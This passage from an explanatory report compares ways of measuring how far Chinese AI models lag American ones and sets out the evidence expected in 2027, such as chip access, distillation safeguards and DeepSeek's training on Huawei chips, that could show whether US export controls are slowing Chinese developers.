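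Suppose the best American model scores 140 on 1 January, a new one scores 150 on 1 July, and a Chinese model scores 146 on 1 October. The Chinese model's lag is three months if measured from the release of the American model just above it, and nine months if measured from the one just below. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 146 in mid-to-late April, which gives a lag of about five and a half months. scaling01 prefers the last approach, fitting smooth curves, because it depends less on release dates.

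Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because they are differences in scores and cannot be converted to months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. A three-point gap is about one month's progress on a test where leading models improve by three points a month, but gaining the same three points might take a year near the top of the scale.

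Epoch AI's average lag of seven months is the most useful starting point because Epoch applied one method over several years. The lag is consistent with export controls slowing Chinese developers, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it, since American companies also had more money, more experience and an earlier start.

Several people expect the gap to grow. Tao cites a CNBC report that it could widen through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation. Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months in its headline. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much, but thought China could match or beat America at making practical AI affordable. American companies might therefore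 still face competition from cheap models even if the gap between the best models widens.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The November rule and the new safeguards against distillation will test US export controls in 2027, because Chinese developers depend on foreign chips to different degrees. Moonshot rents most of its pretraining capacity abroad. Zhipu has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, although Reuters' report suggests the company still needs some foreign computing.

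| Main source of Chinese progress | What would probably happen in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Rented or smuggled American chips | Moonshot slows down much more than Zhipu |
| Distillation | Both slow down, even if they find enough chips |
| Their own methods and researchers | Both release strong models at close to their usual pace |

If both companies slow down, the cause will be hard to identify, because chips and American models' answers became harder to get at about the same time. It would help to know when each company lost access to the chips and when it lost access to the answers. A delay that began before 19 November more likely comes from the safeguards, while one that begins when a rental contract ends more likely comes from the rule. A wider gap could also mean that American developers had sped up.

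Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing which chips they used and for how long, as DeepSeek did for V3. The same information for V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3, along with the amount of training data that came from other companies' models, would show how efficiently each was developed. Companies that may have used banned chips or broken another developer's terms have little reason to publish it.

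DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next leading model on Huawei's chips, which would test the controls more directly. If the model comes within a few months of the best American ones, and DeepSeek did not rely heavily on distillation, the controls will have lost much of their power to slow China. If the training run fails or takes far longer than planned, Nvidia's chips will look hard to replace. A model that is only cheap and popular would not show whether the controls are working, because DeepSeek has already made such models.

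tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest considering what would happen if American developers slowed down. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, Chinese models would soon catch up. If it depends mainly on American models and chips, Chinese developers would slow down too.
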